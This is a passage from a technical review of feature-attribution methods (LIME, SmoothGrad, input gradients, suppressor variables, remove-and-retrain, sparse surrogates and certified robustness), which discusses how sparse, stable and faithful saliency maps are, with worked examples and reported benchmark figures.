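Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, with words as features, that used at most ten words for any one review. They then used each explanation method to select ten words and measured recall, the fraction of the words the model used that appeared in the explanation.

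LIME, with 15,000 samples per review, had a recall above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets. One comparison method picked ten words at random. Another, Parzen, fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and took the words with the largest gradients, and its recall was low. A greedy method removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed. It did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing.

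Recall doesn't count false positives, so if the model uses only four words and the explanation lists ten, the unused words on the list don't lower recall. An explanation that listed every word in the review would have perfect recall. The experiment is good evidence that LIME ranks the words the model uses near the top, but it can't show how dense the explanation would be without the selection step, because the length was fixed at ten words.

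In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so the whole mechanism is known. One of their classifiers has "common" features, which add the same amount to every class's score. The final softmax step turns scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so these features can't affect the probabilities.

Even when the relevant features are known, whether a non-zero score is an error depends on which output the method explains. Suppose two classes have the scores $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$. The gradient of the first class's score is (1, 0, 1), but the gradient of its softmax probability is proportional to (1, −1, 0). Both are correct, and SmoothGrad keeps the zeros in both at every smoothing scale. A benchmark whose ground truth for $x_3$ is zero will record a false positive if the software differentiates the score.

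### An uninformative block beside an informative one

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, controlled the data instead of the model. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset consists of two square blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

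A fully connected network and a ResNet18 both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the line pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the line pattern, while the maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the random placement was responsible, so they made a second dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it highlighted the digit but not the pattern. In the first dataset, the gradient at one image also highlighted places where the informative features appear in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

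A score on the line pattern is correct as a statement about the gradient, because a non-zero derivative means that the class score changes when that pixel changes. The blanking test instead measures whether the existing pattern decides the class. A network that looks for digits in both places will react to new strokes in the pattern even if the pattern contains no digit. The networks trained with the digit on top are consistent with this explanation. Their accuracy dropped from 100% to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom, so they had barely learned to look for digits there.

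The map misleads a reader who takes a highlighted pixel as evidence that the model used that pixel for this prediction. Shah and colleagues make this objection, and it is fair because many people read saliency maps that way.

Smoothing did not remove the leakage. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tests SmoothGrad in an appendix, with $\sigma$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On ordinary networks, the maps still highlighted both blocks. On adversarially trained networks, and on networks trained on images with the digit always on top, they highlighted only the digit. These results were judged by eye, and the appendix does not measure the maps' density at each $\sigma$.

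A simplified version of the dataset allows an exact analysis. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. Theorem 1 covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. At least one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient that is the same size on all five coordinates where the label can appear and zero on the other five. In an experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

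The classifier in the proof depends only on the sum of the first five coordinates, so smoothing doesn't change the relative values in its saliency map. Each input has one informative coordinate, but the model uses all five on every input, so the map correctly highlights five.

Adversarial training rules this solution out. Shah and colleagues allowed the adversary to change each coordinate by up to 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 from each of the first five coordinates of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …) turns their sum from 1 into −0.75, which is the wrong class. The adversarially trained network highlighted only the coordinate that held the label. A simple function that behaves like this ignores small values:

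$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\Big[\max(0,\,x_j - 0.35) - \max(0,\,-x_j - 0.35)\Big].$$

At the same input, this function's gradient is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the other four. But the function is only locally sparse, so smoothing gives those four coordinates nonzero scores. The table gives their share of the total score in the exact SmoothGrad map.

| σ | Sum of the first five coordinates | Function that ignores small values |
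|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient) | 80% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 68% |

Both functions classify every input in this dataset correctly, so knowing which features are informative isn't enough to predict either column.

Nobody knows the true features of ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues used a substitute measure called DiffROAR. They kept the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in every image, set the rest to zero, trained a new network on the result and measured its accuracy. They then did the same with the $k$% of pixels with the smallest gradients. DiffROAR is the first accuracy minus the second, so a random ranking scores zero on average.

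For ordinary fully connected networks, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive results on all four datasets.

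DiffROAR relies on the assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* lists as its main limitation. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so a map with a thousand tiny non-zero scores can have the same DiffROAR value as one with a thousand zeros. These results therefore measure whether gradients rank pixels usefully, not how dense the maps are.

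### Suppressor variables

An uninformative feature can also be one that the best possible model has to use. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal $s$ mixed with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

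$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The second channel, $x_2$, is useless on its own for predicting $s$. But $x_1 - x_2 = s$ exactly, so the best linear model has weights (1, −1). Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress the noise in another feature.

The gradient of this model is (1, −1), and SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the same scores at every $\sigma$. A faithful explanation has to give $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$. Someone who knows only that $x_2$ is unrelated to the target would count the weight on $x_2$ as a false positive.

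Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe how this could mislead a doctor. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a large weight, and the doctor may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

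Shortening an explanation to its largest weights can remove the relevant feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average value of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$, and the noise in the two features is correlated. The best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on $x_2$ as on $x_1$, so top-1 selection would keep $x_2$ and drop the only feature whose average differs between the classes.

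In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that many explanation methods give in a problem of this kind. Gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all give weight to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues treat this as a failure because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, the correct answer depends on the data, so a method that uses only the model can't find it.

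The 2021 benchmark of Wilming and colleagues applies the same definition to images of 64 pixels, with a signal in the left half and a disturbance across the top of both halves. They trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets and checked whether each method scored the signal pixels above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME levelled off near 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfect. The model's weights produced the least sparse maps. The sparsest came from methods that shuffle one feature at a time and from Anchors, which looks for a small set of features sufficient to determine the prediction. These sparse maps still included pixels unrelated to the class.

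Nonlinear models can have suppressors too. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start from two independent signals and a disturbance, with $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, which a model can recover exactly from

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3).$$

The gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. When $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 1, 2)$, so the suppressor has half of the total absolute weight. Because this $f$ is quadratic, SmoothGrad returns the same map at every $\sigma$.

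As a remedy for linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is $s$, which is unrelated to $x_2$, so the suppressor's score becomes zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to local surrogates by using training data near the input, and in their three-feature example the suppressor's score falls almost to zero.

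But this correction can make the explanation of a sparse model dense. Applied to the model and correlated features from the ridge example, it would change the scores from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). The new scores show which features vary with the output in the data, not which ones the model uses.

Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, and tested sixteen explanation methods, including LIME. They measured precision as the fraction of the shape's pixels that were among the highest-scoring pixels. Precision was lower on average when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. Training on pixels transformed to be uncorrelated brought the average nearly back to its level on uncorrelated backgrounds,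 although the gain varied between methods and models. Because this training produces a different model, the result doesn't show that the explanations of the first model were wrong.

### How much weight falls on uninformative features

Recall and precision compare only the highest-ranked features. The share of the total absolute score that falls outside the informative set measures unwanted density more directly. Katakam (2026) reports this share in *AGOP-IxG* for three artificial tables, each with 20 features, five or six of which determine the class. The explained model in each case is an ordinary neural network with four hidden layers.

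| Task | Equal scores for all features | LIME | Input × gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | 17% | 30% | 16% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 75% | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Interactions between features | 70% | 63% | 54% | 50% |

On the interaction task, LIME's scores are not much better than equal scores for all 20 features. The input × gradient column shows that the networks do respond to the noise features, so most of the weight on them does not come from the methods themselves. Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, so a feature that the network ignores gets exactly zero, but the noise features get a share of 30% to 54%.

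Training encouraged the networks to use the noise features. On the two nonlinear tasks, they fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, but their test accuracy was about 85%. Katakam attributes this gap to label noise alone and scores only correctly classified inputs, on the grounds that the network may use other features when it is wrong. But the same network classifies all the inputs, and its derivatives with respect to the noise features don't vanish when its answer is right.

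LIME puts less weight on noise features than input × gradient does in the linear task, and more in the two nonlinear tasks. The first result would be expected if the derivatives fluctuate around zero and partly cancel across LIME's samples. The extra weight could come from sampling error, since LIME had only 1,000 samples per input, or from a wider neighbourhood in which the network uses more features. The benchmark doesn't separate these causes, and it doesn't include SmoothGrad.

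Similar doubts apply to many other tests. Lee and colleagues warn that the features marked as relevant in artificial data may not be the ones an imperfectly trained model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same criticism of several benchmarks for tabular data, because they fix the true features without reference to the model.

*Feature salience* (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, some of them on images without watermarks. When a test image had a watermark, it stood out in the maps from all five attribution methods, whatever the training data. A network trained without watermarks may still respond to their sharp edges. Some of the methods, such as integrated gradients, also weight each pixel by how much its value differs from a reference image, which favours bright marks. The maps alone aren't enough to distinguish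 these explanations.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of $\sigma$ on density. That would require SmoothGrad maps at several smoothing scales, a sparsity measure such as the Gini index, and a model known to use specific features, such as a hand-built network like those of Lee and colleagues.

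## Measurements on trained image and language models

Nobody knows which pixels an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses, so researchers can't count the errors in its saliency maps. They can still measure how concentrated the scores are, compare the maps of two networks trained for the same task, calculate how far smoothing moves a map from the raw gradient, and remove the highest-scoring pixels to see how much accuracy falls. Only the first of these measures density. The others measure stability or faithfulness, and a method can do well on them without making the map any sparser.

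### The Gini index of smoothed maps

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the Gini index of SmoothGrad maps at several smoothing scales for VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

| σ as a share of the pixel range | Gini index |
|---|---|
| 0 (gradient) | 0.539 |
| 10% | 0.544 |
| 20% | 0.532 |
| 30% | 0.515 |

A little noise made the maps slightly more concentrated, and more noise made them less concentrated. Exact averaging can have either effect, as in the earlier examples of the ripple and the maximum.

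All four maps are dense. For comparison, scores drawn from an exponential distribution have a Gini index of 0.5, with the top tenth of the pixels holding a third of the total score and the top 59% holding nine tenths. Smoothing at the usual settings therefore starts from a dense map and changes it only slightly.

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three networks. Its results agree with the first paper's, but they aren't independent evidence because the same four researchers wrote both papers.

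| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ResNet50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

The second paper introduces AdaptGrad. With noise at 20% of the pixel range, about one value in eight in a noisy copy is darker than black or brighter than white, and the paper attributes the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these values. AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own $\sigma$. At the recommended setting, $\sigma$ is the pixel's distance from the nearer end of the range divided by 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel gets a $\sigma$ of 22% of the range and a nearly black one gets a $\sigma$ close to zero.

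This also reduces the total amount of noise. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, the average $\sigma$ would be about 11% of that range. In the VGG16 experiment, plain SmoothGrad also had a higher index at 10% noise than at 20%, so part of AdaptGrad's advantage may come from adding less noise, regardless of where the noisy values fall.

The direction of the effect on sparsity is less consistent when smoothing is combined with other methods. Zhou and colleagues applied ordinary Gaussian noise and AdaptGrad's noise to five kinds of map on each of the three networks. One kind was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input. Ordinary Gaussian noise lowered the Gini index in 11 of the 15 cases and raised it in four, while AdaptGrad raised it in 14.

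Sampling error could explain some of the decrease. The error in an average of 50 copies is roughly Gaussian, so if it makes up much of a computed map, it pulls the index towards 0.41, the value for random Gaussian draws, even if the exact average is more concentrated. Repeating the measurement with several thousand copies would separate this error from real dependence on more pixels.

The shape of the noise distribution also affects the index. In their first paper, Zhou and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. Averaged over three networks, the index was 0.559 for the gradient, 0.520 with Gaussian noise and 0.508 with Cauchy noise. This order is expected if noise that reaches further picks up more features, but extreme pixel values may also make the network behave in ways it never does on photographs.

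### Why a smoother map need not be sparser

Smoothed maps often look much cleaner than raw gradients, even though their Gini index is about the same. The index ignores where the scores are in the picture, while a viewer notices whether neighbouring scores are similar. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this visual graininess with the expected frequency. They take the Fourier transform of the map across its height and width, average the power over all directions, and scale the result so that the power at all frequencies adds up to one. With $S(\omega)$ for the share of power at spatial frequency $\omega$, the expected frequency is

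$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

Expected frequency is higher for maps whose scores change from pixel to pixel than for maps with broad patches of similar scores.

The paper attributes the grainy maps of ReLU networks to the corner in the ReLU. The gradient jumps at the corner, and a jump contains every frequency, with power that falls only as $1/\omega^2$. Rounding the corner with a Gaussian makes the power at high frequencies fall much faster. These frequencies describe how the output varies as pixel values change, whereas graininess is variation across the picture. A theorem connects the two for data in which nearby features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. If the network's power falls slowly at high frequencies, so does that of its gradient map. The proof uses a linear approximation around one sharp change and results about kernel methods, and the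 paper advises caution where the kernel view fits real networks poorly.

The experiments support the prediction. In a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient had an expected frequency (in units of $10^{-4}$) of 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with rounded ones. SmoothGrad lowered the first figure to 0.286 but the second only slightly, to 0.196, because the rounded network had little fine detail to remove.

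Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradient of the original model and that of the surrogate the explanation implicitly describes, added up over the training data. For many methods nobody can write down that surrogate, so the paper estimates the gap by the absolute change in expected frequency:

| Method | ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
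|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| GradCAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad had the largest gap on the small ReLU network, while GradCAM had the largest on both ImageNet models. GradCAM builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer and enlarges it to the size of the image, so it has little fine detail on any model. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the backward pass. Its maps on ResNet50 were grainier than the plain gradient, while SmoothGrad's were smoother. The gap is an absolute value, so it does not distinguish between these two cases.

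A small gap doesn't show that two maps agree. Shifting a map sideways leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so a map that highlighted the wrong side of the picture could have a gap of zero. The paper presents this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, which is true for measuring graininess but not faithfulness. For SmoothGrad, the gradient of the surrogate is the smoothed map itself, so one can calculate the distance between the two maps directly, as Ye and Farnia do with their fidelity error.

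Expected frequency also doesn't measure sparsity. A map with one bright pixel is as sparse as possible, but it counts as very grainy because its power is spread evenly over all frequencies. A uniform grey map is perfectly smooth and has a Gini index of 0. Shuffling a map's pixels can change its expected frequency but not its Gini index. Mehrpanah and colleagues also replace the scores with their ranks before measuring the frequency. All maps without ties then contain the same numbers in different places, which removes any difference in sparsity between them.

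SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, not over neighbouring pixels. If a linear model's weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, its map is equally grainy at every $\sigma$. Maps of trained networks become less grainy because the networks' gradients change between noisy copies.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Ye and Farnia's theorems concern training sets that differ in one example. Testing them directly would take far too many training runs, so Ye and Farnia instead trained two ResNet50s on disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the networks' maps for the same test images. Each smoothed map was the average of the maps for 100 noisy copies of an image, with noise at 15% of the pixel range. Other comparisons used public networks with different training recipes or architectures.

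Agreement between maps was measured in two ways. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical maps. Overlap is the number of pixels among the 500 highest-scoring in both maps, divided by the number among the 500 highest-scoring in at least one.

| Networks compared, plain gradient maps | Structural similarity, before and after smoothing | Overlap, before and after smoothing |
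|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different training images | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150, 0.179 | 0.050, 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102, 0.167 | 0.035, 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201, 0.201 | 0.047, 0.100 |

An overlap of 0.122 means that the two maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57 without smoothing. Two random sets of 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture would share about five. Smoothing increases agreement, but more than three quarters of the top pixels still differ between two networks with the same architecture. Keeping only the top 1% of pixels in each smoothed map would therefore give mostly different explanations for the two networks.

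Smoothing raised the overlap in all 16 of the paper's comparisons, which also cover integrated gradients, GradCAM and a variant of GradCAM. It raised structural similarity in 13 of them. Similarity fell from 0.268 to 0.242 for integrated gradients on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and from 0.872 to 0.846 for GradCAM with different training images. The GradCAM maps score high on structural similarity because they consist of a few broad patches, but their top pixels had an overlap of only 0.110 before smoothing.

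Ye and Farnia also measured the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps, on ImageNet and on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. The distance fell consistently as $\sigma$ grew, while the fidelity error rose. The falling distance is weaker evidence of agreement than the overlap, because smoothing can shrink all the scores, which reduces the distance but doesn't affect the overlap. The overlap and structural similarity improved most at a suitable choice of $\sigma$, so a very large $\sigma$ isn't necessarily better.

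Which error matters more depends on what the explanation is for. The paper suggests that someone looking for the cause of a particular misclassification needs an explanation that is faithful to the trained network. Someone using a network to learn about a disease from medical images needs results that would hold if the network were retrained.

Greater agreement doesn't show that either map has become more accurate. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with the raw gradient maps of an adversarially trained one. As the number of noisy copies averaged increased to 800, the structural similarity between the two networks' maps rose to about 1.4 times its starting value. But the networks behave very differently, with the ordinary one classifying 76% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and the adversarially trained one 56%. Smoothing may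 therefore also make the maps of two retrained models more alike without revealing anything the models have in common.

Beyond 50 copies, the ordinary network's maps looked stable, but adding more copies still changed their individual scores. Bansal and colleagues found that the pixel-by-pixel difference between maps with 50 and with 800 copies was over five times as large for the ordinary network as for the adversarially trained one.

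### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, the best-known test based on removing pixels. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour, and trained ResNet-50s from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy indicated a better ranking of the pixels. They tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each condition.

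Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs lowered the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than from missing information.

The 63.5% figure also makes it hard to justify a short list of essential pixels. If a random tenth of the pixels carries most of the information about the class, then many different small sets of pixels would be almost equally good for identifying it. A sparse map can show which set one network relies on, but another network could rely on a different one, as the low overlap between retrained networks suggests.

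A single gradient map did no better than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad, with 15 copies, did worse than the single map. Squaring the gradients before averaging them did far better than both the single map and the random ranking on all three datasets, as did VarGrad. Derivatives of opposite sign can't cancel in either of these two methods.

According to Hooker and colleagues, the squared version was also the default in the public SmoothGrad code, though the 2017 paper doesn't describe it. Some maps labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore be averages of squares.

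Later work weakened the case for treating these scores as measures of faithfulness. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the class. For example, if a map outlines a bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained network can recognise.

The benchmark also favours contiguous patches. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, without using any information about a model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after the scattered removal and 28% after the rectangle. A network can often infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a larger missing region such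 as the bird's head.

Blurring a saliency map turns scattered high scores into patches, so it should improve the map's benchmark result. Song and colleagues tested this on nine kinds of map and baseline, three datasets and three removal rates. A Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each score with the highest one nearby did so in 74. Neither operation uses the image or the model, so neither can add information about the model to the map. The results were similar on ROAD, a later benchmark designed to reduce other biases in pixel removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps raised their score to about GradCAM's.

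The ranking can fail badly. Suppose an image has two pixels and the first alone determines the label. One explainer correctly reports which pixel each of several models uses. Another always names the first pixel, whatever the model does. Removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label, so the second explainer scores better, even though its explanations contain no information about the model. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a map's benchmark score can improve while the map loses all its information about the model.

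The squared averages may succeed partly because of the preference for patches. Where derivatives flip sign at random, averaging the signed derivatives over 15 copies ranks neighbouring pixels almost arbitrarily. Averaging their squares gives neighbouring pixels similar scores if their derivatives fluctuate by similar amounts, so the highest-ranked pixels form patches.

The test needs an adjustment for models that are sparse by design. If a model uses three of 40 features, a retrained model may learn to use the other 37, in which case its accuracy is not evidence about the first model's explanation. Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the features the original model ignores and then retraining.

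### Sparse surrogates for language models

When a language model answers a question from a long document, an analyst can use sentences as features, which are more natural than pixels. The analyst can delete some sentences and measure how likely the model still is to produce the same answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) fit a linear surrogate to such measurements with the lasso and found that a statement in a response usually depended on only a few of the sentences supplied, even when the document was long.

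This sparsity reduces the number of queries needed. Least squares would need at least 101 deletion patterns for 100 sentences, but the lasso can work with fewer if most of the true effects are close to zero. *ContextCite* obtained useful surrogates from 32 patterns. These surrogates predicted the effects of new deletions more accurately than scores based on attention or sentence similarity. That accuracy is better evidence than the lasso's zeros, which prove nothing by themselves.

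A linear surrogate represents repeated information poorly. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and the model's score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so an explanation based on single deletions assigns zero to both. If each sentence is kept with probability one half, the best linear surrogate gives each a weight of 0.5 and explains two thirds of the variance. But it predicts a drop of 0.5 when only one sentence is deleted, although the true drop is zero.

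Adding a term for the pair makes the surrogate exact, because the score equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. The number of possible pairs and larger groups grows very quickly with the number of features, so this is practical only if few of them matter. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume this and search for the important groups with a sparse Fourier transform. Their method handles inputs with around 1,000 features and reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many model queries. It relies on the observation that when a large group of features matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

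Sparsity in this sense means that few of the possible groups are important. Fifty important pairs are a tiny fraction of the roughly 500,000 possible pairs among 1,000 words, but they can involve 100 different words. A surrogate can therefore be sparse enough to fit from a limited number of queries and still be too long for a person to read.

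## Experiments that aim for maps both sparse and stable

Smoothing makes the saliency maps of image networks more stable but leaves them about as dense as before. Researchers have tried to get both sparsity and stability by changing how the map is computed or how the network is trained. A map computed in a new way still explains the user's existing network, but retraining produces a different network, and the map then explains that one instead.

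### Marking the top pixels in each noisy copy

Sparsified SmoothGrad, which Levine and colleagues introduced, uses sparse maps only as an intermediate step. For each noisy copy of the image, the method takes the absolute value of every entry in the gradient, then sets the largest fraction $\tau$ of these values to 1 and the rest to 0. It then averages the resulting maps over all the copies. With $\tau = 0.1$, the map for each copy of an ImageNet picture has about 15,053 non-zero entries, one for every ten colour values.

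Averaging makes the map dense again. A colour value's final score is the share of copies in which it made the top tenth, so the score is zero only if the value never made the top tenth in any copy. With 8,192 copies, a value with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the top tenth in each copy has a 99.97% chance of a non-zero score.

In the largest-of-four example, marking the top quarter of the features changes nothing, because each noisy copy's gradient is already a single 1 and three 0s. At the input (0.01, 0, 0, 0) with $\sigma = 1$, Sparsified SmoothGrad therefore gives the same map as SmoothGrad, roughly (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with a Gini index close to 0.

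For an image with $\tau = 0.1$, the index ranges from 0, if every colour value is equally likely to be in the top tenth, to 0.9, if all the copies have the same top tenth. The density of the map therefore depends on how consistently the network relies on the same pixels under noise, as it does for SmoothGrad.

Sparsified SmoothGrad can also give a non-zero score to features that the model does not use, which SmoothGrad never does. In a linear model with 100 features, only three of which have non-zero weights, the tenth-largest gradient entry is 0. With $\tau = 0.1$, the published definition marks every feature whose entry is at least that large, so all 100 features get a score of 1. Software that broke the tie and marked exactly ten features would still mark seven unused ones. Marking only non-zero entries would fix this.

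To get exact zeros, an analyst has to apply a cut-off after averaging. The averaged marks are selection frequencies, like those in stability selection, and the analyst can keep only the pixels whose frequency is above, say, 75%.

### The top-K certificate

Levine and colleagues designed the method to resist attacks, in which a small change to an image rearranges its gradient map without changing the predicted class. They measure the damage by counting how many of the $K$ highest-scoring entries are still in the top $K$ after the change. Their certificate is a lower bound on this overlap that holds for every change to the image of Euclidean length at most $\rho$.

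The certificate works for any scores between 0 and 1 that have been averaged over Gaussian noise. Write $\bar h_i$ for the averaged score of entry $i$. Changing the image by $\rho$ can change $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Two scores can therefore approach each other by at most $2\rho/\sigma$ on that scale, and entry $i$ stays at least level with entry $j$ if

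$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_j .$$

With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, an entry that scores 0.8 stays ahead of every entry that scores 0.67 or less.

These comparisons give a lower bound on the overlap through a counting argument. Let $K = 100$ and suppose the 80th-largest score is safely ahead of the 120th. If the overlap fell below 80, at least 21 new entries would have to join the top 100, and at least one of them must have originally ranked 121st or lower. The original top 80 are all still ahead of that entry, so they are in the top 100 too, which contradicts the assumption that the overlap fell below 80. The overlap is therefore at least 80.

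In practice, the software has to estimate the averages from $q$ noisy copies. With probability $p$, all $n$ estimates are within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

of the exact values. For an ImageNet picture with $p = 0.95$ and the usual 50 copies, $c$ is 0.395. Each of the two scores could be off by that much, so the certificate applies only to pairs of scores that differ by at least 0.79, even if the attacker hardly changes the image. The scores themselves only range from 0 to 1. This is why Levine and colleagues drew 8,192 copies, which lowers $c$ to 0.031 and the required gap to about 0.06.

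Even then, the certificates guaranteed almost nothing for the scaled version of SmoothGrad, which fits each copy's absolute gradients into the range 0 to 1. Averaging the squares instead was worse, with a best guaranteed overlap of 0.023%.

A few very large gradient entries are the likely cause. After scaling, they push nearly all the other scores towards zero, where the gaps between scores are too small for the certificate. A "relaxed" version of the method supports this explanation. Like the earlier version, it sets entries outside the top tenth to zero, but it scales the remaining entries instead of replacing them all with 1. Its certificates were nearly vacuous until Levine and colleagues also clipped the largest 1% of entries to a common value, which made them almost as good as those for plain marks of 0 or 1. Setting small entries to zero was therefore not enough, because the scores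 also had to be spread out between 0 and 1.

A second guarantee applies to single entries. Suppose a colour value is marked as being in the top tenth in at least half of the noisy copies. On average only a tenth of the values are marked per copy, so at most a fifth can be marked in half or more of the copies. With unlimited copies and a negligible attack, the value is therefore sure to stay in the top fifth of the final map. With 8,192 copies, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.03$, the guarantee weakens to the top 35%.

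These certificates cover only tiny attacks. Colours in an ordinary image file have 256 levels, and a change of length 0.03 lets an attacker move at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Levine and colleagues tested much larger changes on CIFAR-10, using an attack that searches for the most damaging change. The relaxed version of their method held up considerably better than SmoothGrad and about as well as the average of squares. The average of squares had negligible certificates on ImageNet, so a weak certificate doesn't mean that a map is easy to attack.

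### Certifying one pixel at a time

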